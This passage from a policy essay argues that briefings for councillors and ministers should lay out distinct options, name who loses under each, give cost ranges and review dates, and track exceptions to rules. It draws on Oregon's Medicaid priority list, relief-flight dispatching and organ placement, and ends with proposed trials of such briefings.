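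Decision-makers can usefully discuss three options that differ this much. An optimiser could supply 50 more plans between B and C, but they would mostly obscure the choice. The table should include keeping things as they are, because some people lose out under that option too. The staff who choose the options could steer the decision, so councillors and affected groups should be able to ask for another option, which the software can usually calculate quickly.

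The table counts pupils, families and dollars separately because councillors would learn very little from a combined score. Oregon's current formula, described in Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), gives treatment for schizophrenia a score of 3,600 and treatment for a mild sprain a score of 2. A legislator can rank the two treatments from these scores but can't tell what a patient would lose without either one.

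The briefing should give ranges where they could affect the decision. Option C spares 4,500 younger pupils an early start at a cost of about $1,300 per pupil per year, with a range of $900 to $2,000. A councillor willing to pay up to $2,500 per pupil can vote now, while one willing to pay no more than $1,200 has reason to ask the bus company for better estimates first.

These figures are forecasts, and analysts should answer for them. The council should answer for deciding whether it is worth $6 million a year to give older pupils a later start without making younger ones start earlier, and that question should be put in a separate sentence. Kasy has written that evidence "is no substitute for value judgements". If staff recommend an option, they should say which judgment the recommendation relies on. For example, they could write "we recommend B if the district can't give up 60 teaching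 posts" instead of just "we recommend B", which conceals the judgment.

This format allows the compromises Coyle defends. One councillor may vote for C to protect teenagers' health and another to protect parents' jobs. Neither has to convince the other, because they only have to agree on an arrangement whose effects they have both seen.

Finally, the briefing should give a review date and the figures the council will check then. Oregon has revised its list every two years alongside the budget, and moved cochlear implants up when better evidence became available. For the school district, the review might compare the number of families paying for extra care with the 1,500 to 3,500 that staff predicted.

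### When exceptions pile up

A review should happen ahead of schedule if officials are already departing from the rule in large numbers. Under Oregon's earlier method, commissioners adjusted more than 70% of cases by hand. After they adopted a new formula in 2008, which gave preventive care and chronic illness more weight, they had to adjust fewer than 5% of the lines. When people correct most of a rule's results, their corrections decide the policy in practice, and it makes sense to rewrite the rule to match. The drop in adjustments shows that the new formula fits the commissioners' judgment better, but not that their judgment is right.

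Other Oregon exceptions never reached the people who drew the line. Bodenheimer describes doctors who sometimes recorded a diagnosis above the line for an illness below it. One health plan approved a $75,000 treatment of unproven value for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, although it was below the line. The state paid most plans a fixed amount per member, so such decisions cost it nothing extra and gave legislators little reason to notice them.

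To make exceptions useful as evidence, an agency should decide in advance how many of the same kind will require whoever approved the rule to review it. Suppose the relief agency flew 60 flights in three months, and on 18 of them dispatchers used an exception to send power equipment that took five places each. This displaced 90 pallets of food, enough for 9,000 people, most of whom waited another day. The agency could give ministers these figures and show how other rules would have handled the same 60 flights. If a rule had held five places on each flight for power equipment until two hours before loading, all 18 requests would have gone through without an exception, and the agency could have filled those places with food on the other 42 flights.

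Ministers could adopt the reserve, leave the decision with dispatchers, or conclude that food should come first and tell dispatchers to stop. All three are legitimate, so the paper shouldn't assume that frequent exceptions should become the rule. Out-of-sequence organ placements grew to almost a fifth of American transplants, but that alone didn't prove that the ranking was wrong. If legislators had seen only how often coordinators skipped the list, they might have legalised the practice without considering the patients who were skipped. Alongside the number of exceptions, the paper should therefore include the reasons officials gave, the people displaced, and the requests officials refused.

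Some problems are too urgent to put to a minister first. Officials could have the power to change the rule at once, as the Panama Canal Authority did in the drought, provided the change lapses after, say, 60 days unless politicians approve it.

### Testing whether a briefing matters

None of the four cases compared a briefing of this kind with the papers politicians normally receive. A first trial could give about 190 local councillors the same realistic but hypothetical decision. Half would get an ordinary report with one recommended plan, and half would get a table of options showing who would lose under each. If 30% of the first group and 50% of the second chose to pay for more buses, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

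A different vote isn't necessarily a better one, so the researchers should also ask councillors afterwards who would lose under the plan they chose. They could vary the figures too. If councillors are as likely to pay for the buses at $12 million as at $2 million, the numbers in the table aren't affecting their decision.

Another test is whether councillors' votes match their own priorities. Shmueli (2017) provides a model. The study used policy-makers' stated preferences to rank 34 medical technologies, then compared that ranking with the decisions of the Israeli Basket Committee, which chooses which technologies Israel will fund. Councillors could similarly state their priorities a month before the trial, and researchers could check whether the briefing brought votes closer to those priorities.

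Councillors don't risk angering parents when they cast hypothetical votes, so the next step would be to introduce the briefing in real councils, in random order, over two or three years. Researchers could then count how often councils changed a plan before approving it and how often they withdrew one after a protest, as Boston did. They should also count the decisions that councils postponed or never made. If naming the losers leads to more deadlock, and people in need wait longer as a result, then the vagueness that Coyle defends was useful.
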